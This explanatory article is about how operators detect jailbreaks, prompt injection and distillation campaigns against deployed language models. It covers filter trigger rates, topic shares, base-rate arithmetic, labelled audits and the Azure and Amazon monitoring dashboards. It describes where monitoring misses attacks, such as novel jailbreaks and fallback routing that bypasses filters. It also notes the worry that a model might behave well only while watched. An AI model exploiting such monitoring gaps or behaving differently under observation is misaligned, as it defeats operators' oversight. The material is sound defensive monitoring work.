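# Detecting attacks on deployed language models from filter activity, rejected topics and unusual responses

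## Filters, logs and the three signals

A language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Most people use one through a company's chat website, coding assistant, or API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model). Some users try to get things the operator forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon, or enough responses to build a copy of the model. Operators try to prevent this by training the model to decline such requests and by using filters, which are separate programs. An input filter checks a request before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the response before it reaches the user. Either filter can block the text or just flag it.

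Filters also leave records. If an operator notices that blocks have doubled since yesterday, or that they now concern a different subject, somebody may be attacking the service. The operator gets this hint before anyone has read a conversation and labelled it as an attack. How useful this hint is depends largely on what the operator has counted, so it helps to begin with one request.

### One request, from filter to review

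Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) against a web server. A company's own security tester and a criminal can make this request in the same words.

Text that the user never typed can set off an input filter. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, its filters run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and content from connected services. *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, extends filtering to the documents that a firm loads into the database its model searches.

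If the filter fires on the exploit request, the service records the event. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer receives a policy category, a short explanation, the number of tokens (pieces of words) read and produced, and the name of the model that answered. The document's sample record has the category "cyber", with 412 tokens read and none produced. The model's name matters because many blocked requests still get an answer after the service hands them to a less capable model.

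If the input filter lets the request through, a filter can still cut off the model's response partway. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, although an investigator might find it the most useful part of the record. If no filter fires, the log typically holds an ordinary exchange, with the time, account, request, response, and any actions the model took with software tools.

Review happens later and usually starts with an alert. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* is a ready-made alert rule for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. When the alert goes off, an analyst identifies the account that triggered the blocks, checks its other alerts from the past 48 hours and reads its prompts and responses from the past 24 hours. The analyst also has to rule out a harmless explanation, such as someone testing a new model or an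 updated policy.

The company that runs a model and the customers who build on it have different logs. In June 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make one set of filters on its Fable 5 model visible, so that flagged requests would openly fall back to an older model. Before that change, a customer counting blocks in its own logs would have missed the requests these filters flagged.

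### Blocks, refusals and bans

People easily confuse filter blocks with refusals, partly because vendors use the words loosely. When one of Anthropic's filters stops a request, the API returns the stop reason "refusal", even though the model may not have written anything. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from a refusal that the model itself writes in ordinary text. Requests that fail a validation check return an error with code 400, but a filter block returns a successful response with code 200, so an operator who watches only error rates will not notice it.

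*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, also separates blocks from refusals. It calls them "system-level" refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, and "model-level" refusals, where the model writes that it declines. A block carries a code, but someone counting the model's own refusals has to recognise them in the text. *UniSAFE* searched the first 20 characters of each output for phrases such as "I cannot". Refusals are harder to recognise when a model half-complies, or opens with a warning and then helps, and *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists such responses among those that keyword matching cannot reliably sort.

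It is also useful to count blocks and refusals separately because blocks depend on where the operator has set the filter, while refusals depend on how the developer trained the model. If refusals rise while blocks stay flat, someone may have found wording that gets past the filter to the model.

A decision to ban a customer's account generally rests on many requests. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model into risk levels. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and if those requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, it loses access. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the customer attaches a stable identifier to each person's requests. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI acknowledges that legitimate security work will occasionally trigger these systems, and it offers an appeal.

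A single flag means much less than a ban. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice of an extra check does not necessarily mean OpenAI has found a violation. OpenAI also states that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself close an account. Bans therefore tend to come days after blocks. They also make blocks harder to count, because once the operator has banned an attacker, every further attempt returns an account error, and an analyst has to decide whether to include those errors in the total.

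### The attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker might present the request as fiction, or encode it in a form that the model can decode but the filter can't.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or the user's. The attacker can type the text into the conversation (direct injection) or plant it in a document, email or web page for someone else's model to read (indirect injection).

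In a distillation campaign, someone sends a model a very large number of queries, against the provider's terms, to train another model on the answers. Each query can look ordinary, but the volume and pattern of the queries reveal the campaign.

People also use models for ordinary crime, such as writing fraudulent emails or malicious software. They may not need to trick the model, because much criminal work consists of tasks that any office might request, such as translation, debugging and writing polite letters.

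### Three signals

The trigger rate is the share of requests on which a filter fires, for one filter and one period:

trigger rate = flagged requests / all requests

A sudden rise in filter activity might reveal that someone is trying out hundreds of variants of a jailbreak. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) gives some reason to expect jailbreaks to trigger filters. It tested known techniques against whole systems, filters included, and found that nearly all of them could be detected by at least one filter. This is a generous standard, though, because an operator runs only its own filters.

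Safety tests also measure the fraction of responses that a filter flags. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) computes an "unsafe rate", the share of all responses that a filter model called Llama Guard marks unsafe. The prompts in a test stay fixed, so a change in the rate must come from the system under test. But prompts in live traffic change every day, so the operator has to compare the rate with a baseline, meaning its normal level and variation.

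Changes to the filter can distort that comparison. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a new filter system at Anthropic flagged 0.05% of production traffic, where the company had reported 0.38% for the previous one. An operator who switched from one to the other might see the trigger rate fall more than sevenfold even if no attackers had left. The rate also depends on which part of the system the operator counts. In one two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a first filter that used little compute sent about 10% of traffic to a stricter second filter and blocked nothing itself.

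The unit of counting also matters. Anthropic warns that a conversation that continues after a block without a reset will keep producing blocks, so one persistent user can look like many. Automatic fallback, if a customer has switched it on, can instead lower the block count. For about an hour after a block, the service can send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model, so the original model's filter cannot fire on them.

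The second signal is the rejected-topic distribution, the shares of blocked or refused requests that fall under each topic. For flagged requests:

topic share = flagged requests in a topic / all flagged requests

A jump in biology's share of blocked requests might reveal a group working on one dangerous subject, even if the total number of blocks hardly changes. But shares can also mislead, because they always add up to 100%. Suppose a filter blocks 60 requests about cyberattacks and 40 about biology one day, then 60 and 140 the next. The cyberattack share falls from 60% to 30%, although the number of blocked cyberattack requests is the same. An analyst therefore needs the counts as well as the shares.

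Data on rejected topics is only as good as the categories the provider uses to label blocks. Anthropic currently lists five named categories, while its earlier billing guide for Fable 5 listed three. Some blocks have no category, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent. When a provider adds a category, the shares of the existing ones can shift suddenly even if users' behavior hasn't changed.

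The third signal is an unfiltered input with an unusual response, meaning that no filter stopped the request but the response or resulting action differs from what such requests normally produce. For example, if a user asks an assistant to summarise an inbox and the assistant forwards a message to an unknown address, that might reveal an indirect prompt injection. This signal has no standard formula. *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection*, an early draft of a security checklist, says operators should watch for "deviations from typical output patterns", but doesn't say how to establish what is typical. Operators have to choose what to measure, such as the response's length, its subject or the tools the model used, and then learn the normal range for each kind of request. This takes far more work than counting blocks, but of the three signals, only this one can catch an attack that no filter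 or refusal has stopped.

### Errors and base rates

A filter produces a true positive when it fires on an attack, a false positive when it fires on a harmless request, a false negative when it misses an attack, and a true negative when it passes a harmless request. The table shows an invented example with 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and a filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly fires on 1% of harmless requests.

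| | Filter fires | Filter does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless request | 999 false positives | 98,901 true negatives | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate, the share of all requests that are attacks, is 0.1%. Accuracy, the share of all requests that the filter handled correctly, is 98,991 out of 100,000, or about 99%. A filter that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%. Precision, the share of flagged requests that were attacks, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. More than nine in ten flags are false alarms because harmless requests are so much more common than attacks.

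The same arithmetic limits what the trigger rate can reveal. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* for the false positive rate. Then:

trigger rate = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

With the numbers in the table, the trigger rate is 1.09%. If the number of attacks doubles overnight, the rate rises to 1.18%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation. If the filter instead wrongly fires on only 0.01% of harmless requests, the same doubling raises the trigger rate from 0.10% to 0.19%, which is hard to miss. A filter with few false positives therefore makes a rise in attacks easier to notice, as well as disrupting fewer harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that their filter flags 0.05% of all traffic, which suggests that such filters exist, because the false positive rate cannot be much higher than the share of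 all traffic flagged.

Keyword matching can have high precision and still miss many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risk, compared keyword matching with human labels, for which two people marked 200 responses from 32 models as refusals or not. When the keywords marked a response as a refusal, they were right 93.0% of the time, but they missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. UniSAFE's keywords caught every refusal in a manual check by its researchers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results may not conflict, but an operator should be cautious about assuming that a borrowed keyword list will work on other traffic.

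### What NIST found on monitoring

The fullest recent official survey of AI monitoring comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with federal staff, one with outside experts and a larger one with a consortium that NIST runs. It also draws on a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same themes.

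The result is six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it is secure against attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

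The short section on security, 3.2.4, refers readers elsewhere for the reporting of incidents and vulnerabilities. It adds one barrier, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The worry is that a model might behave well only while someone is monitoring it. The section barely mentions outside attackers, whom filters mainly exist to stop.

Section 3.2.4 does not mention any of the three signals. Rao and colleagues record the lack of agreed methods in section 3.1.1, which covers methods and tools for all kinds of monitoring. Participants complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how" and that nobody had a plan for what to do after finding an anomaly. None of this is evidence against the signals, since NIST's own summary, *New Report*, describes the main contribution as documenting challenges and expert views.

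In the survey's section on functionality, which bears most directly on early warning, participants wanted baselines and thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. They also lacked reliable labels to check a system's outputs against. Rao and colleagues quote a finding from a digital health paper that such labels are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment.

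## Why accuracy metrics warn late

An operator who wants to know whether a filter still works will probably think first of accuracy. People who monitor other kinds of machine learning mostly do the same. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic papers and industry writing, lists 45 works that aim to detect a decline in a model's performance and only six that aim to monitor a model without labels.

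Accuracy tends to fall late in an attack or not at all. Operators can't compute it until someone has labelled the requests. Attacks are so rare that even a large campaign hardly changes it. A test set contains only attacks that somebody already knew about, and a random sample of live traffic will seldom include a new one. These four arguments aren't equally strong, and some numbers help to show where each one holds.

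### An invented service

Suppose a service gets 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless requests. With these made-up numbers, the filter flags 900 attacks and 3,996 harmless requests a day, so only about 18% of its 4,896 flags are real attacks.

One day a group with a new jailbreak sends an extra 700 attacks. The filter catches 490 of them, or 70%, because it is less effective against an unfamiliar technique.

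| | Ordinary day | Campaign day |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000,700 |
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Attacks caught | 900 | 1,390 |
| Attacks missed | 100 | 310 |
| False alarms | 3,996 | 3,996 |
| Flags | 4,896 | 5,386 |
| Share of flags that are real | 18.4% | 25.8% |
| Accuracy | 99.59% | 99.57% |

If each request sets off the filter independently of the others, the daily number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 70 (the square root of 4,896). The extra 490 flags therefore amount to seven standard deviations, an increase that would almost never happen by chance, while accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points.

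This comparison makes the trigger rate look better than it would in practice. The figure of 70 covers only sampling noise, but real traffic also varies from day to day because people ask for different things. The example also assumes that the number of false alarms stays exactly constant, which no real service could count on.

The invented filter is fairly realistic but somewhat dated. It flags 0.49% of traffic, close to the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its earlier system and about ten times the 0.05% for its newer one. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% rate in a month-long shadow deployment that ended on 1 January 2026, in which the filter ran on real traffic without affecting users. If the invented filter had a tenth as many false alarms, the same campaign would stand out by more than 13 standard deviations.

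### Labels arrive after review

The filter produces its verdict almost immediately, but the label needed to check it doesn't exist until a person or another program has read the request.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they didn't make, and in medicine it can last for years.

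Delayed labels can make an alarm useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier whose performance worsened over time, with an alarm that fired when precision dropped more than 5% below its baseline. When labels arrived instantly, the alarm fired soon after the decline began. In other runs, labels arrived a week, a month or a year late, and the alarm could not fire until they did. With delays realistic for mental health outcomes, which run from months to years, it never fired during the simulation.

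Language models may not have the same problem. A bank has to wait for its customers to notice fraud, but when someone uses a jailbreak, the request and the response are already in the log, and the operator can label them as soon as somebody reads them. The delay then depends mostly on staff and money, and a second language model could read them in seconds.

However, human review is hard to scale up as a system gains users, according to Rao and colleagues. A model labels requests quickly but makes errors, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that most of those errors are false positives when violations are rare. Suppose a labelling model catches 90% of attacks and wrongly labels 1% of harmless requests as attacks. On the invented service it would report about 10,900 attacks on an ordinary day, when there were really 1,000. An operator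 could still watch for a rise in that number, but would then be using the labelling model as a second filter and its count as a second trigger rate.

Some requests also can't be labelled from the log. A request for a working exploit, for example, could come from a security tester or a criminal, and the operator may not learn which until a victim complains, as happens with bank fraud.

Even where labels come late, signals that don't need them won't necessarily do better. The same simulation included several statistical checks on the classifier's inputs. One gave occasional alerts unrelated to the real decline, and another never gave any. Solozobov got more encouraging results on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset, after adding artificial changes and withholding labels for a simulated 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that need no labels detected the change every time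 the inputs had shifted, but detected nothing when fraudsters' behaviour changed and the transactions looked the same as before.

This blind spot may matter less for jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assume in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that the mix of prompts changes over time but the correct label for any given prompt does not. A new jailbreak is new text, so the inputs change whether or not the filter reacts. The assumption doesn't hold for the exploit request. If more criminals and fewer testers sent it in the same words, the number of flags would stay the same.

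### Rare attacks and the base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging what an alarm means without considering how rare the event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Because the disease is so rare, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most flags in the previous section's table were false alarms for the same reason.

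Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records. If every event takes up ten records, the network has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but its false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%.

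By then the person in charge of security has probably stopped checking the flags. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false, and on the invented service more than four in five flags are false.

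The part of the argument that bears on accuracy is what Axelsson calls the fallacy "in reverse". When no alarm goes off, there is nearly always nothing wrong, however bad the detector is. On the invented service, 99.99% of unflagged requests are harmless, and the figure would still be 99.9% if the filter caught no attacks. Nearly all the decisions that accuracy counts as correct are harmless requests left unflagged, so a filter that never flags anything would again have higher accuracy than the real one, with 99.9% on an ordinary day and 99.83% on the day of the campaign.

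In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in only 0.04% of a sample of user prompts at OpenAI, and hateful threats in 0.017%. When they checked the labellers' work, they noticed that accuracy could be "arbitrarily high" because there were so many harmless examples to agree about.

Attacks are rare, so they reduce accuracy only slightly, but the drop may still be detectable. If the operator somehow had a correct label for every request, the campaign would raise the number of errors from 4,096 to 4,306. The standard deviation of that number is about 64, so the rise would be 3.3 standard deviations. This is a weaker signal than the flags give, because only the 210 attacks that the filter missed reduce accuracy, but an attentive operator might well notice it.

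The detection rate, the share of attacks that the filter catches, is arguably a better metric here than accuracy because it falls noticeably on the day of the campaign, from 90% to 82%. But to compute it, the operator has to find the 310 missed attacks among about 995,000 requests that the filter let through.

The base-rate argument also means that a single flag is weak evidence of an attack, since any one flag on the invented service is probably a false alarm. The argument applies less to the daily count, because if the number of false alarms is about the same every day, 490 extra flags still stand out.

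### Known attacks and random samples

Many operators test a filter on a fixed collection of labelled attacks and harmless requests. This test can't warn of a new attack, because an unchanged filter will get the same score on the same examples whatever is happening in live traffic.

Axelsson described a similar weakness in intrusion detectors that compare activity with a list of known attack patterns. They have trouble with unknown attacks, and somebody has to keep updating the list. Unlike these detectors, a filter that learned from examples can recognise attacks that resemble those examples without matching them exactly. But this ability fades. When Piet and colleagues left a detector unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

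Tests can include new attacks if the operator pays people to invent them. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack Anthropic's newer filter for an estimated 1,736 hours, and in about 198,000 attempts they found one attack that counted as high-risk. Such testing is valuable before a launch because it helps show what a skilled attacker could do, but it doesn't show whether anyone is doing it now.

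To learn that, an operator could label a random sample of live requests. Random samples measure common events well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's earlier filter, used 5,000 conversations to measure how many extra refusals the filter caused. The 0.38% figure corresponds to about 19 conversations.

Missed attacks are much rarer than that. A random sample of 2,000 requests from the day of the campaign would contain, on average, 0.4 of the 210 campaign attacks that the filter missed. The chance of finding at least one is about a third. To raise that chance to 95%, the operator would have to label roughly 14,300 requests.

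Finding one missed attack in a sample of 2,000 wouldn't prove much either, because the filter misses 100 attacks on an ordinary day. A sample that size would contain at least one missed attack on 18% of ordinary days and on 46% of days like the day of the campaign. The sample's accuracy would help even less, because the sample would contain an average of 8.2 errors on an ordinary day and 8.6 on the day of the campaign.

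Operators can find more harmful content by choosing which samples to label instead of picking them at random. Markov and colleagues compared random selection with a method that favoured content their existing model scored as harmful or was unsure about. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 samples of production traffic and labelled about 2,000. Hateful threats made up 0.03% of the randomly selected samples and 0.67% of the targeted ones, or 22 times as many. At those rates, 2,000 random samples would probably include no hateful threats, while 2,000 targeted samples would include about 13.

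Targeted selection greatly weakens the argument about random samples, at least for attacks that resemble earlier ones. But it depends on the existing model's scores. If the model scores a new jailbreak as clearly harmless, the operator will find it only by luck.

### The trigger-rate equation

The trigger rate needs no labels, but it has its own weakness, which is easiest to see from the equation in the previous section. In the notation that is more usual in statistics, let *q* be the trigger rate, *π* the base rate, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. (The previous section used *b* for *π* and *d* for *t*.)

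Out of *N* requests, *πN* are attacks, and the filter flags *πtN* of them. The other (1 − *π*)*N* are harmless, and the filter flags (1 − *π*)*fN* of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives:

*q* = *πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*

The invented service has a trigger rate of 0.490% on an ordinary day (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.004) and 0.538% on the day of the campaign.

The operator sees only the trigger rate, *q*, which depends on three unknowns. The same 490 extra flags could come from 700 attacks with a new technique, of which the filter catches 70%, or from 544 attacks of the familiar kind, of which it catches 90%. Or there may be no new attacks, and the false positive rate has risen from 0.4% to 0.449% because a virus is in the news and thousands of worried people are asking about it.

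An operator who knew *t* and *f* could solve the equation for the base rate:

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from the study of disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way for a medical test that makes errors. The estimator fails when *t* equals *f*, because a test that is equally likely to be positive for healthy and ill people can't show how many are ill. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close.

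On the invented service, *t* and *f* are far apart, and the difficulty comes from the numerator. The trigger rate *q* on an ordinary day is 0.490% and the false positive rate *f* is 0.4%, so most triggers are false alarms. An operator who mistakenly believes that *f* is 0.3% would calculate about 2,100 attacks instead of 1,000, and one who believes it is 0.5% would calculate minus 116.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, had the same problem. It concludes that when about one case in a thousand is real, the corrected count is "meaningless" unless the classifier almost never produces a false positive. It therefore corrected only the count for reports that a first pass had already picked out, about 78% of which were real cases.

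Changes in the trigger rate are a more robust guide than its level. An operator who wrongly assumes that *f* is 0.5% will estimate minus 116 attacks on the ordinary day and 427 on the day of the campaign. Both estimates are badly wrong, but they differ by about 540, as they would with the right value of *f*. The error cancels out as long as *f* was the same on both days. The estimate of 540 is still below the true figure of 700 because it assumes that the filter catches the new attacks as often as the old ones.

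If the filter catches none of the new attacks, the number of flags stays at 4,896 and the trigger rate falls only slightly, because of the 700 extra requests. No correction to the trigger rate can reveal the attacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real case in which a language model checked the work of AI agents that handled transactions. The model flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper concludes that "no reweighting of that signal can recover the truth". The problem remains even if the filter catches some of the attacks. Catching one in ten of the campaign's attacks would add only 70 flags, which is a single standard deviation.

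### The case for labelled audits

The operator therefore still needs labels, even though accuracy is a poor alarm. One use for them is deciding how suspicious a request must look before the filter fires. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), an earlier version of the same argument, Axelsson warns that making an attack pattern more general to catch more variations also increases the risk of false alarms. Without labelled examples, the operator can't tell how many attacks a new setting will catch or how many false alarms it will raise.

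*t* and *f* also have to be estimated from labeled examples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about language models that grade other models' answers. In practice nobody knows the grader's error rates in advance, so researchers have to estimate them from labeled examples before they can interpret its scores. For a filter, examples from live traffic are best. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic, where the texts were usually much longer.

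Labels are perhaps most useful right after the trigger rate rises. Suppose an analyst on the invented service sees 5,386 flags and reads a random 500 of them. About 129 of the 500 will be real attacks if the campaign caused the rise, and about 84 if false alarms did. Chance variation is about 10 or less in both cases, so an afternoon or two of reading can probably identify the cause, which can't be determined from the trigger rate alone.

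Markov and colleagues designed their audits on a similar principle. For each category, they drew ten samples that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model rated as more likely harmful than not. Auditors relabelled these, and the researchers computed a score that combines precision with the share of harmful samples found. They report that this worked much better than random selection for rare categories. The audit was a check on the labellers, though, and it would miss harmful content that neither they nor the model had flagged.

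Researchers are also trying to monitor models with fewer labels. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between models as a sign that performance is getting worse. Their method is meant to avoid false alarms when the data change harmlessly, which the trigger rate can't do. They tested it on standard benchmarks and hospital data, but patients, unlike attackers, don't try to evade detection. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for tests that need few labels and have known error rates. They don't treat delayed labels, the problem on which NIST quoted them, as a reason to give up on labelling.

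Random samples of unflagged traffic are also useful because they can accumulate. If the campaign continues and the operator labels 2,000 random requests a day, after two weeks the samples will contain about nine missed attacks, where three would be normal. The operator would then notice the campaign, but about two weeks later than from the flags. If the filter misses the campaign completely, the operator can't detect it from the flags, but three days of samples should contain about five missed attacks, where fewer than one would be normal.

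## Block rates on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service

Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft cloud service that companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Microsoft runs the filters and gives each customer a dashboard showing what the filters block. The person watching the block rate therefore often works for a company that neither trained the model nor built the filters.

### What customers see

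Microsoft calls the dashboard Risks & Safety monitoring. It covers one deployment at a time, meaning one model that the customer has set up with its own filter settings. According to Microsoft's documentation from July 2025, the dashboard has charts of:

- the number of blocked requests and the block rate over time
- blocked requests in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence)
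- the block rate over time for each category
- the severity of flagged content in each category, including content that the filter flagged but did not block

Microsoft suggests using the first chart to spot "any unexpected activity", but the only action it recommends for these charts is adjusting the filter. Qiyang (2024), who announced the dashboard for Microsoft in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, also presented it largely as a way to tune filters without annoying harmless users. Qiyang also listed a chart of requests containing words or phrases on the customer's own blocklist, but the 2025 documentation doesn't mention that chart.

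Customers can also get the underlying numbers. These are the main ones in Microsoft's list of metrics from April 2026, which has no separate count of blocklist hits:

| Name in the portal | Name in the API | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked Volume | RAIRejectedRequests | Calls that the filter rejected |
| Harmful Volume Detected | RAIHarmfulRequests | Calls that the filter found harmful, whether or not it blocked them |
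| Total Volume Sent For Safety Check | RAITotalRequests | Calls that the filter checked |
| Potentially Abusive User Count | RAIAbusiveUsersCount | Users whose behaviour suggests abuse |

The block rate is RAIRejectedRequests divided by RAITotalRequests. An operator could easily choose Azure's older Blocked Calls metric by mistake, but it counts calls that exceeded a rate or quota limit, and Microsoft tells customers not to use it for this service.

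Azure samples these metrics every minute. Customers can split the blocked count by region, deployment, model version, category and "TextType" (which presumably separates prompts from responses), but not by user or filter version.

The dashboard's four categories are a more serious limitation. By June 2026, Microsoft had renamed its filters "guardrails", and they could also detect jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection and personal information. The 2025 dashboard had no categories for these, cyberattacks or biological weapons. A plain request for exploit code might not trigger any of the four. The 2026 metrics are also broken down by category, but Microsoft's list of metrics doesn't name the categories, so they may cover more by now.

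By mid-2026 Microsoft was advertising that its Foundry platform could provide some of the missing information by showing jailbreak attempts in Defender, its security product, and tracking "behaviors prevented" from week to week. A short attack is hard to notice in a weekly total. The previous section's invented service has 4,896 flags on an ordinary day, or about 34,300 a week, so the 490 extra flags from the one-day campaign against it would raise the weekly total by only 1.4%.

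The dashboard's report on potentially abusive users is more useful for identifying who is behind a rise. For each user, it gives the number and share of harmful requests, a breakdown by category, and an abuse score from 0 to 1 with its recent trend. Customers get the report only if they attach a user identifier to each request and connect their own database to store the results. Microsoft advises them to check the findings against other information before suspending anyone.

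According to Qiyang, the score is a weighted combination of labels from several sources, including small machine learning models and prompts to a language model. The system then reports either every user above a threshold or the *N* users with the highest scores. A top-*N* list always contains *N* people, even when nobody is misusing the service, so a rise in abuse doesn't make it longer.

### Microsoft's own abuse monitoring

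Microsoft also monitors for abuse itself. Qiyang explains that its monitoring covers a customer's whole Azure OpenAI resource (roughly, the customer's account with the service), while the dashboard's report covers the customer's individual users.

According to Microsoft's July 2025 description, classifiers first look for harmful content in prompts and responses, and algorithms then score the pattern. The score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. This seems like a sensible way to use filter activity, because one user who tries 50 versions of a jailbreak is more worth investigating than 50 users with one flag each.

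If the pattern looks abusive, a language model may review a sample of the text. A Microsoft employee may read the sample if the automated review is inconclusive or unavailable. When the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

Customers who don't want Microsoft's staff to read their confidential data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring". Microsoft then doesn't store their prompts and responses for human review, and no employee reads them. As of June 2026, Microsoft accepted applications only from customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program, and some advanced models had stricter conditions.

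Microsoft may still use AI models to check an exempt customer's text as it passes through the service. If these checks detect signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review.

Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. The filters still run for customers exempted from that review, so the trigger rate remains available, but nobody at Microsoft can read flagged requests to find out whether a rise comes from attacks or false alarms. The customer has to do that from its own logs.

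### Amazon's metrics

Amazon offers a similar filtering product, Bedrock Guardrails. According to Amazon's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics*, its closest equivalent to Blocked Volume is InvocationsIntervened, the number of times a guardrail intervened. Customers can break this number down by input or output, guardrail version, and policy type.

Amazon's version breakdown is an advantage because it can show whether a rise began when the customer changed its settings. Amazon also splits the total number of checks by version and by input or output, so a customer can compute a separate trigger rate for each. Microsoft's total has neither breakdown.

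But Amazon's policy types are coarser than Microsoft's harm categories. The types are content, topics, words, sensitive information and whether an answer matches its sources, so hate and violence would both count as content. Neither company lists a breakdown by user for these metrics.

Amazon is more explicit about attacks. AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* tells customers to use the InvocationsIntervened metric "to catch jailbreak or data leakage attempts", but doesn't explain how large a rise should worry them.

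### How much blocks vary anyway

How far the campaign stands out depends on how much the number of flags varies on ordinary days. The previous section's figure of seven standard deviations above normal counted only sampling noise, about 70 flags a day. If ordinary changes in traffic add a standard deviation of 5%, or 245 flags, the combined standard deviation is √(245² + 70²), or about 255 flags.

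The campaign is now only 1.9 standard deviations above normal. It brings the total to about 5,386 flags, and an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off at 5,660, so the campaign probably won't trigger it. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because if the operator ignored the 5% variation and set the alarm three sampling deviations from normal, it would go off on about two ordinary days in five.

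Counting flags over a shorter period can help reveal an attack. If the whole campaign arrived within one hour, the number of flags in that hour would rise from about 204 to 694. Requests vary by time of day, but a count more than three times the usual one would be hard to miss. Automated searches for gaps in a filter can produce many blocked requests, which is a reason to examine requests in batches instead of one at a time.

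### Telling an attack from other causes

Even when a rise is too large to be chance, it may not be an attack. The customer may have made the filter stricter, a large new client may have brought different requests, or an event in the news may have prompted harmless questions. The breakdowns usually differ between these cases:

| Cause | Accounts | Category | Input or output | Filter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
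| Attack from a few accounts | A few have many flags | Often one | Either | No change |
| Filter update | Flags rise for many accounts | Often one | Depends on the update | Rise starts with the new version |
| New customer | Extra flags come from new accounts | Depends on its business | Either | No change |
| News event | Many have one or two flags | Usually one | Mostly input | No change |

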